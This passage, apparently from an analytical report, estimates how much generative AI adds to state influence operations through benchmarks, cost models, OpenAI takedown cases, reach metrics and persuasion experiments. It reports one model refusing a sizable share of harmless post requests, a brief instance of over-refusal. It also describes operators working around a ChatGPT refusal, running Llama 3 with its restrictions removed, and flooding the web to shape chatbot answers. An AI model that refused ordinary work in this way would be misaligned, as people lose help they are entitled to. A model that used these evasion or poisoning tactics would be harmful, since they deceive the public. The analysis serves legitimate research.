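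The papers are also weak evidence of harm. GoLaxy claimed that its system had already produced political effects, but firms that sell influence have reason to exaggerate. In the podcast, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta said that leaked Chinese documents tend to include the number of messages posted but little about how people responded. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which the Chinese campaign opposed, won the 2024 presidential election. Benson points out that nobody knows whether it would have won by more without the campaign.

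### What capability tests measure

*InfoOps Bench* measures how often a model will write a social media post promoting a claim from state-linked sources. The July 2026 version covers 17 models, and each post is requested in four ways, from a plain request to one that gives the model an invented role. A separate model judges whether the reply kept the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. The share of replies that did either ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral.

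A model can score low for reasons other than detecting propaganda. Haiku also complied with only 70% of requests for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of those requests but only 18% of requests for well-documented statements critical of China.

In Musser's cost model, AI starts to save money when 25% of its drafts are usable. Only three of the 17 models complied less than 25% of the time, and a fourth was almost exactly at that level. This suggests that refusals eliminate the savings from only a few models. The comparison is loose, because an operator could reword a refused request, and a post that repeats a claim may still be too dull to use. The benchmark's developers say that it measures how readily a state campaign could use a model, and that measuring any effect on beliefs would take a different approach.

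Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on ordinary computers could stay in character, but did not measure persuasion. Four models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions as eight political personas, and one of the four scored how well every reply, including its own, fitted its persona. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. The personas were also unusually consistent, which might help investigators detect them.

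A model that does well on such tests adds harm only if an operator chooses it, gets more from it than from whatever they would have used instead, and reaches people who believe the result. The tests are more useful for ruling out a large effect, since a model that cannot write usable Hungarian posts will not add much to an operation that needs them.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns with 10,000 artificial social media users. Each simulation ran twice, once with 1,000 AI-run propaganda accounts and once without. Over 13 such pairs, the propaganda raised the users' trust in Russia by an average of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. In a separate set of runs, it lowered their trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

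These results depend on a rule the researchers wrote for how opinions change. Each time a simulated user sees a relevant post, the user's opinion moves. The size of the change depends on another model's rating of how persuasive the post is, how much the user trusts the post's source, and a fixed rate of change. Doubling that rate would roughly double the movement. The simulation also had one propaganda account for every ten users, far more than most real audiences face. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

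The simulation compares an AI campaign with no campaign, so it cannot show how much AI adds, even in the simulated setting. Measuring that would require a third set of runs in which the propaganda accounts post copied or human-written messages.

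## Estimating what operators would do without AI

An operator who cannot use a particular AI tool can hire an actor, edit an old photograph, download a different model or give up. The first three are substitutes, and the better the substitute, the less harm the tool adds. Cheaper content is therefore weak evidence of added harm unless we also know what the operator would have done without the tool.

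### The price of a copy made without AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 uses of AI that WIRED recorded in the 2024 elections. They first judged whether anyone had meant to deceive. A fake video of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive, but parody, a chatbot's mistaken answer and a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech did not. Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis typed messages to voters and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out.

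For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance if the operator had hired a photo editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Four of the 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan treat fraud as a separate problem, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

One of their examples is a set of pictures Donald Trump shared of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which implied that Taylor Swift's fans supported him. Several were AI-generated, but his campaign could have handed out free T-shirts at a rally and photographed the people wearing them. Two of the pictures were real photographs of one supporter. In India, someone made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict Narendra Modi's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a video.

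Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. Their estimates show that a substitute for AI was affordable. But their conclusion also requires that operators would have used the substitute and done about as much harm with it, and its price alone doesn't show either.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had ordered the calls, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he arranged the calls.

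Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning he emailed it to Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, who made the recording with ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Carpenter said the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*.

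The rest of the operation did not need AI. Kramer supplied a list of likely Democratic voters, chose a number linked to a former state party chair as the caller ID, and hired a company to place the calls. He asked for about 25,000 calls, and the company placed 9,581.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an impersonator could have done the job about as easily, because the call was a fixed recording. The timing supports their argument, since the calls did not go out until the evening after Carpenter finished. An FCC commissioner also noted in a statement on the case that people had already used illegal robocalls to suppress votes.

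After the press had named him, however, Kramer said he was trying to warn people about AI, not to influence the primary (Ramer 2024). If that is true, hiring an impersonator would have defeated his purpose. He would have made no calls without AI, so all of their harm is attributable to AI. If he instead wanted to keep Democrats at home, he could have used an impersonator, and AI added little.

The FCC found that he intended to deceive voters. He chose a local number because people would be more likely to pick up, texted Carpenter to tell him to keep quiet when the story broke, and admitted his role only after Carpenter had gone public. This evidence makes the second reading more likely, but the replacement cost is the same under both.

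### What the price leaves out

Suppose the 39 deceptive cases did equal harm, and that without AI the operators in 30 of them would have paid for a substitute that worked just as well, while those in the other nine would have done nothing. AI then accounts for 9 of the 39 cases, or 23% of the harm. If the operators in all 39 would have paid, AI accounts for none of it. A price of a few hundred dollars is consistent with either assumption.

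The cases are also a selected sample, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing. A network of fluent fake commenters is harder to notice than a single fake recording of a famous person, and hiring people to write its thousands of messages could cost far more. The average saving among all operations may therefore be larger than among the 39. Reporters may also prefer striking fakes that are unusually hard to make without AI, which would make the average saving among all operations smaller than in the sample.

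Even an accurate price per item can mislead when an operator wants many items. At $300 each, copies of all 39 would cost $11,700, a small sum for a government, but a thousand videos would cost $300,000. Each additional language could raise the cost further, because it may require another writer or actor.

AI can also vary a campaign's wording, which the cheap substitute of copying one caption cannot do. In the interview study *Generative Propaganda*, an Indian influencer explained that people who want to make a hashtag trend use ChatGPT to write the captions because fact-checkers recognise repeated wording and expose the campaign as sponsored. They still pay people to post, since labour is cheap. Copying one caption costs almost nothing, so AI saves no money here, but it may help the campaign last longer. A comparison of production costs would miss this benefit.

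The risk of being identified can deter operators even when the price is low. Indian fact-checkers told the same researchers that use of ElevenLabs for voice clones dropped off after the company began charging about $1 a month. The researchers think the fee mattered because it tied users to identifiable payment accounts. Hiring an impersonator carries a similar risk, because that person can talk to the police or the press, as Carpenter did. Someone who makes a clone alone on their own computer avoids both risks, and may go ahead where a person who needed an accomplice would not.

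### Why creators often use AI openly

Fear of exposure may also explain why deceptive deepfakes were rarer in 2024 than many people had expected. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 72 people, including Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make content for a living. These creators often made their use of AI obvious with a watermark or a cartoonish style.

Some feared the law. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media startup, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. He later signed a public transparency pledge with others in the industry and added a visible watermark to his work. Others worried about losing work. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a marketing firm and runs a popular Instagram page, said his industry is small and nobody would hire him if he were caught doing something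 shady.

Many creators also had no need to deceive. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so that viewers would know it was not real. He said people who understood the message did not care. Such content could still be part of an influence operation if someone hid who had paid for it. Otherwise it falls outside the definition, and an analyst should exclude it from the estimates of harm both with and without AI.

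Without AI, a creator who avoids deceptive deepfakes because of the law or their reputation would probably avoid deceptive Photoshop work for the same reasons, so cheaper tools will not change much for them. But legal and reputational risks hardly restrain anonymous accounts or operators in another country. The evidence about creators is also one-sided, because the researchers interviewed none in Taiwan, and people describing their own work have reason to emphasise their scruples.

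### When a model refuses

Developers rarely learn what an operator does after their model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which the company did. The case is evidence about the counterfactual in which one developer's model is unavailable but all the others remain.

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan's six parts included accusing her of far-right leanings, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered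 every part of the plan except praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators then found posts that matched the report. The posts included memes and a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont", and appeared on sites including X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, though apparently not with OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone saw the campaign. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

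The refusal did not stop this campaign and delayed it by about two weeks at most. This is unsurprising because the operator had resources that OpenAI could not have taken away by refusing requests. The user's reports described 300 people doing such work in one province, and experiments there with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight models that the teams ran themselves.

The refusal's effect on the campaign's quality is harder to judge. With ChatGPT's advice, the operators might have written better Japanese or chosen better targets. They had to replace their first hashtag with a more idiomatic one in November. This unit's posts usually drew little engagement, so the campaign's low engagement is not evidence that the refusal worked. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had more than 300 shares or comments. If the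 campaign would have reached almost nobody with or without ChatGPT's help, the refusal prevented almost no harm.

OpenAI knows about the campaign partly because the user came back to polish a status report. Someone who gave up after a refusal would have had no report, so cases in which refusals work are less likely to be discovered. A lone activist with no staff and no model of their own might well give up. The case also cannot show what would happen without generative AI, because some of the memes came from other AI tools.

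A Russian network of fake news sites called CopyCop appears to have changed models. The Next Web (2024) reported in May that analysts at Recorded Future, a security firm, believed the network used OpenAI's technology. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, with their restrictions removed, that the operators were probably running on their own servers. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Changing models evidently did not stop it from growing, although it might have grown faster or written better articles with a stronger model.

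Operators can also use people to produce content. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT for some of the work, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

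One case cannot give a substitution rate. A developer could estimate one by recording every campaign that its model refused to help plan and then searching for each one online. If the model refused 50 campaigns and the developer later found 35 of them, the refusals stopped at most 15, or 30%. The true figure would be lower if some of the 15 ran unnoticed or if their planners would have dropped them anyway.

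### What a fixed budget buys

For an operator who would have run a campaign anyway, AI's effect depends on how much of the budget goes to content. Suppose content makes up 20% of an operation's costs and AI cuts the cost of content by 80%. Activity that used to cost $100 now costs $84, because the content costs $4 instead of $20. The original budget therefore buys about 19% more activity (100/84 ≈ 1.19).

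| Content's share of costs | Cost of the same activity with AI | Extra activity for the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $96 | 4% |
| 20% | $84 | 19% |
| 50% | $60 | 67% |
| 80% | $36 | 178% |

If content cost nothing, the 19% increase in activity would rise only to 25%, because the operator would still pay the other 80% of its costs. If harm grew in proportion to activity, a 19% increase would mean that AI accounted for 0.19/1.19, or 16%, of the operation's harm. Harm is unlikely to grow that much if the extra posts reach the same people.

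The 19% is a maximum if each extra post needs as much spending on accounts and staff as before. Some operators will fall short of it because they keep part of the savings or can't find enough new accounts to use the extra content. The figure could be higher if AI also made accounts cheaper to run, or if operators could post more from each account without getting caught.

Content's share of costs is one of the most useful numbers an investigator could find, but few such figures are public. Some plans involve little content. OpenAI banned a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who had asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa. The proposal involved recruiting local agents and organising large events, and the user's most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. AI can save little on local agents' wages or venue hire.

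### New operators

The budget calculation leaves out anyone who could not have started without AI. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted such newcomers, but Musser's cost model cannot test that prediction because it assumes an existing propaganda outlet deciding whether to use AI.

Lower costs bring in new operators only if cost was what kept them out. If AI cuts content costs by 80%, a $10,000 campaign that spends 20% of its budget on content would cost $8,400, and the only new operators would be those who could afford that but not $10,000. If content is 80% of the budget, the campaign would cost $3,600, which many more people can afford. AI should therefore bring in more newcomers where content is the main expense, as it may be for a fake news site in a foreign language, than where operators need agents on the ground.

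To find these newcomers, investigators would need to know when each operator began, because new brands often belong to existing operators. CopyCop was one network, but its sites posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers in several countries, and anyone who counted each site as a new operator would have recorded hundreds. Before treating an operator as new, investigators can check whether it shares servers, registration emails or staff with known operators.

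Existing operators can also reach new audiences. In 2025 CopyCop published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time, which Recorded Future sees as a sign of how much language models help such networks expand. On a smaller scale, Shrivastav, the Indian consultant, said his local staff used ChatGPT to translate messages into English for him, so that he, a North Indian, could work anywhere in the country. A count of operators would miss both cases, so it would be better to count each combination of operator and audience.

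A rise in these counts would not prove that AI caused it. Elections and wars also attract new operators, and investigators may be finding more of them. If AI is the cause, the number of new operators should rise most in the languages and media where AI tools have improved most, and soon after they improved. Researchers could compare a language in which the models have improved, such as Swahili, with one they still handle badly, provided that investigators search equally hard in both.

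The best evidence would be an operator's own records from before and after it had AI. For example, records of a plan that a client abandoned in 2021 because translators cost too much, then revived in 2024 with a chatbot, would show directly that AI made the difference. An operator that already had the money, staff and languages would be poor evidence that AI brings in new operators, even if its campaign was recent. Kramer had decades of experience in political campaigns and could have organised a robocall at any time, so he counts as a new entrant only if his stated motive is true.

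New operators may also do less harm than established ones, because many start without followers, contacts or experience. In the earlier example of 100 operations, ten would not have existed without AI. AI accounted for 16.7% of all the harm, assuming those ten did 1.2 units each, the same as other operations using AI. If they did only 0.2 units each, total harm would be 98 units with AI and 90 without it, and AI's share would fall to 8.2%.

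## Measuring whether AI increases reach

Reach is the number of real people who see an operation's content. DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day once its operators were using AI, but its reach would have grown by the same factor only if the extra articles had attracted new readers at the same rate as the old ones. Extra content often attracts few new readers, though operators can use AI in some ways to gain an audience.

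### Limited attention and demand

Extra posts from accounts without followers have little chance of appearing in a person's feed, because platforms favour accounts that the person follows and posts that other people have already reacted to. If platforms chose posts at random, writing more would increase an operation's reach, even though people would not scroll any further. Suppose a person sees 200 posts a day, chosen at random from 5,000. If the operation wrote ten of the 5,000, the person would see 0.4 of its posts a day on average. If it wrote 24, the person would see about one a day.

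Demand also limits reach. The minority who seek out false content already have more than they can read, so a new article mostly displaces another. The operation that wrote it gains a reader, but the number of people reading such articles stays about the same. AI can therefore increase one operation's reach without increasing the total harm from all operations.

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, sees distribution as the main challenge, as Kapoor and Narayanan do (Michigan Public, 2024). Some operators seem to buy or steal an audience. A Russian operation used a Facebook page called Kenya Watchtower that had started out as "Farmtown5". In another case, OpenAI found that an X account with 17,000 followers had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name, then stayed silent until mid-2024. Someone had probably taken it over, and many of its followers may no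 longer have been using X.

### How AI could find new readers

The argument from demand is weaker where people have less to choose from or where AI helps an operator reach a new audience. One way to reach a new audience is to run more accounts. In an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, the instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a person would need 80 minutes to write 20 posts but only about 18 to get them by reviewing a model's drafts. One worker could therefore run about 27 accounts instead of six in an eight-hour day.

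The operation OpenAI called Trolling Stone did not gain many readers by using more accounts. OpenAI reported that the operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and its posts drew single-digit reactions. Most of its comments were replies to its own articles.

Operators can also use AI to fake engagement with their posts. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation, Sneer Review, that often generated both a post and the comments replying to it. If a platform promotes posts that get replies, these comments may help the post reach more real people. The operators also generated critical comments about a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash.

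AI can also extend reach through translation. Stop News, a Russian operation, used ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into French video scripts about Africa, which an AI-generated newsreader read out. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. One TikTok caption contained a mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests nobody with good French had checked it. AI may have let this team work in a language it could not write, although a hired translator could have done the same. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports no sign that anyone reshared the videos or cited them in the media.

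### The elasticity of reach

The elasticity of reach with respect to output is the percentage by which reach changes when output rises by 1%. If the elasticity, written ε, stays constant, then:

reach ratio = (output ratio)^ε

An elasticity of 1 means that twice the content reaches twice as many people, and an elasticity of 0 means that extra content reaches nobody new. The table applies the formula to output that is 2.4 times as high. Its last column assumes that AI caused the whole increase.

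| Elasticity | Reach, relative to before | Share of reach due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 35% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 58% |

The same rise in output could therefore account for a twelfth of an operation's audience or more than half of it. The elasticity could be negative if the extra posts led a platform to find and close the accounts. It could exceed 1 if a topic needs a certain volume of posts before a platform starts recommending it.

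An investigator who knows output and reach in two periods can estimate the elasticity by dividing the log of the reach ratio by the log of the output ratio. If output doubles and readers rise from 10,000 to 11,000, the elasticity is 0.095 / 0.693, or about 0.14. The study of DCWeekly measured the site's output and how persuasive its articles were, but this calculation also needs the site's reach. Views are a poor substitute for readers because an account that posts more often can collect more views from the same followers.

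News also distorts the estimate, because an event such as a war leads operators to write more and people to read more. To avoid this, a researcher needs changes in output that are unrelated to the news. Russian holidays might provide some, since they reduce trolls' posting but don't affect American readers' interest in the news.

### One prompt and six accounts

Posts from a Russian operation allow a natural comparison between accounts. OpenAI called the operation Fish Food, after the Rybar network, whose name means "fisherman". One of its users generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

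The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. That is roughly one view for every four followers on the larger account and one for every 15 on the smaller. The difference in followers therefore matches most of the gap in views, leaving a factor of about 3.6 for everything else, including the wording. Ten more accounts like the smaller one would have added about 570 views, less than 0.4% of what the larger one drew.

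OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely than AI authorship to have determined how many views the tweets got. This is reasonable, but OpenAI compared only AI-written tweets, so the comparison cannot show how many views human-written tweets would have drawn. The accounts were also not a random sample, and OpenAI counted their followers in January 2026, perhaps some time after the accounts had posted. A direct test would need the same accounts to post AI and human text in random order.

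AI-generated text probably added little reach for established accounts. These accounts also posted material that did not come from ChatGPT, so they would have had something to show their followers without it.

### Whether AI-made falsehoods spread further

Images may be different. The study of misleading posts on X by Drolsbach and colleagues, which supplied one of the counts of AI use, also found that posts with AI-made content were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. This is the most direct evidence that AI can help with distribution. An account with few followers can reach many people if others share a striking picture it posts.

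The finding is less informative about influence operations. The AI posts were more often entertaining and positive in tone, and slightly less believable and harmful than the others. A joke picture that spreads widely adds views without adding much harm. The study also included only posts with a correction that raters had found helpful, and people rarely correct posts that nobody has seen. Suppose 1,000 AI pictures and 100 edited photographs each yield ten posts that spread widely enough to be corrected. If the ten AI posts spread twice as far as the ten photographs, AI will look like the better method, even though only 1% of the AI pictures spread widely, compared with 10% of the photographs.

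### The Breakout Scale

Investigators seldom know how many people saw an operation, so many use the Breakout Scale to describe how far it spread. Nimmo published it in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a think tank, before joining OpenAI. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays on one platform and within one community.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or runs on several platforms without reaching real communities beyond its own.
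3. It reaches several communities on several platforms, but the mainstream media do not pick it up.
4. Mainstream media carry its content, for instance by printing an article under a false name.
5. A celebrity, politician or other prominent figure amplifies it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. The table lists their scores alongside later ratings. The rating for Nine-emdash Line, a Chinese operation, comes from a summary by the security company Anvilogic.

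| OpenAI's report | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Posts, comments and articles | 2 or lower |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | Images and text for posts and fake news sites | 3, later revised to 2 |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line (China) | Posts in English and Cantonese | 2 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
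| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Long articles and posts | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | Social media posts | High 3 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Revising articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Batches of comments | 2 |
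| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports | 5 |

The categories are ordinal, so they rank operations without measuring the distance between them. A Category 4 operation does not have twice the reach of a Category 2 operation, and averaging ratings is meaningless. The ranking also does not follow audience size. Fish Food had a tweet with 150,000 views and supplied a network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, yet it ranks below No Bell, whose largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. No Bell ranks higher because news sites published its articles, regardless of how many people read them.

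The ratings also depend on what outsiders can see. Fake replies can make a post look popular, and messages in private groups leave no public trace. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3 because websites in the UK appeared to have agreed to publish its content. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add pages without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating a year after publishing it.

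The scale was not designed to show what AI contributed to an operation, and Dark Clark is the clearest example. In May 2026, by their own account, its operators posed as a regional education office in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. That response made Dark Clark the first operation that OpenAI had rated Category 5. But the fake email depended far more on a plausible address and knowledge of a Polish grievance than on a language model, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence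 Operations* (2026) reports that the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

A low rating can still be informative, because AI cannot have added more reach than an operation had in total. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI (2024) said its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the first five operations. It could not observe how they would have done without ChatGPT, but their audiences were so small that any increase had to be small too.

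The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Categories 4 and 5 in 2026 is much weaker evidence that AI now increases reach. OpenAI decides which operations to investigate and publish, and the table covers only 14 of the 30 it had exposed by October 2026. OpenAI also found that operations that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If this finding rests on the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because the scale puts operations in Category 4 when the mainstream media publishes their content.

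### Bogus Bylines

The strongest evidence that AI can extend an operation's reach comes from invented journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that the company named Bogus Bylines. The operators wrote under seven false names and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, in about a dozen outlets. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, and *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins".

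The operators used ChatGPT to revise long articles in English and to write the emails pitching them to editors. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. The same operators, using the same model, were rated Category 4 for their articles and Category 2 for their comments. This fits the argument that the channel matters most, but AI may have helped the operators get their articles published.

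Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI was more than a shortcut because it gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He says a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago.

The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at six or seven a month, which one competent writer could manage, so AI certainly did not add volume. Not every article had to convince an editor. "Hoskins" posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where staff do not review posts before they appear. Middle East Monitor, which ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, is a better test of Linvill's argument.

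Operators placed articles by invented journalists before they had language models. OpenAI compared the Iranian personas with "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign in 2017. That case shows that a state could use this tactic without AI, but it doesn't show how many of the campaign's pitches failed or whether an Iranian team could have done as well without it.

The No Bell operation, which also used AI, offers a comparison. A ChatGPT user who probably worked from Russia wrote articles for African news sites, many of which appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A news site in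 Ghana published one article with text that was garbled because someone had deleted the dashes, so at least that site did not require polished English.

Editors' checks may matter as much as the quality of the prose. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

To see how much depends on the editors, suppose 100 articles had equal audiences, 20 appeared without review and editors accepted the other 80. If editors would have accepted 60 of the 80 without ChatGPT's revisions, AI accounts for 20% of the operation's reach. If they would have accepted only 20 of them, it accounts for 60%. OpenAI could narrow this range because it can see both the operators' drafts and ChatGPT's revisions. It could show editors both versions, unlabeled, and ask which they would have published.

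Even 60% of this reach might add little harm. An outlet's follower count is a poor measure of how many people read one column in it, and regular readers of sites that oppose the war would probably have found similar opinions there anyway. The harm is more likely to come from the false identity, if readers gave more weight to an independent American writer than they would have given to an Iranian contractor.

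### Chatbots as a channel

An operator can also reach people through a chatbot's answers. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and developers train their models on web text, so an article with no human readers can still influence what a chatbot tells someone. The operator's follower count matters less for this kind of reach, while the amount of text it publishes may matter more, especially on subjects that reliable sources have covered little.

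The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites draw few visitors, so some researchers suspect they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models.

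Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that they repeated them in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network had pushed, and some of its questions were leading, which would raise its figure. Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references to gaps in reliable coverage, not to successful manipulation of the models.

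The number of people affected also depends on how many ask chatbots about the subject. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, a share that has probably grown since. Among a million adults, 9% is 90,000 people. If one in 100 of them asks about a subject on which the network dominates the available sources, that is 900 people. If 5% of those 900 receive a false answer, the network reaches 45 people, and if 33% do, it reaches about 300.

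A count of operations that use AI could miss this channel. The Pravda network could copy and translate articles with older software and still reach people through chatbots. Its operators might then be counted as not using generative AI, even though this channel would not exist without it. Without chatbots, some of those people would have used a search engine and might have found the same articles there.

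## Comparing the persuasiveness of AI and human content

The harm an operation does by persuasion depends on how many people see its content and on the persuasion effect, which is the average change in belief or intention that exposure causes, compared with no exposure. AI's contribution is the effect of AI content minus the effect of the best human content the operator could have used. Suppose an AI-written article convinces 20 readers in 100, and the operator's own writer would have convinced 18. AI added two, but an experiment that compared the AI article with no article would measure an effect of 20.

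### Propaganda articles and repeated posts

The first direct test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used six short articles that journalists or researchers had linked to covert propaganda campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. For each topic, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci a sentence or two from the original, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style, and had it write three new articles.

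In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims on all six. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the control.

| What people read | Agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
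| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, better-written prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Reading a GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with reading no article, 3.9 points less than the original propaganda did. An operator that had replaced its writers with GPT-3 and published every article the model generated would have persuaded slightly fewer readers.

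Only the last row shows a gain from AI. The original articles raised agreement by 23.0 points and the best GPT-3 articles by 28.3, so AI would account for 5.3 of the 28.3 points, or 19%. This probably overstates AI's contribution. The researchers used survey answers to identify the best articles, and an operator would have to run its own survey to do the same. Some articles will also have ranked highest by luck, and the human writers had only one attempt at each topic.

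The survey of DCWeekly's articles likewise found no clear difference in persuasiveness between the copied articles and the AI-written ones.

Operators also rely on repetition, because people tend to find a claim truer and more widely accepted when they have seen it before. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording makes repetition more effective. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. The 1,200 participants saw copied posts, paraphrased posts or control posts.

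People who saw the AI-paraphrased posts gave higher estimates than the control group of the share of the public that believed the campaign's broad claim. The copied posts had no statistically significant effect on these estimates. This doesn't show that paraphrasing worked better than copying, because the two effects were close, at 1.7 and 1.2 on the researchers' scale, and the difference of 0.5 had a 95% interval from −1.0 to 2.0. Neither type of post significantly changed belief in the claims across the whole sample, although the paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

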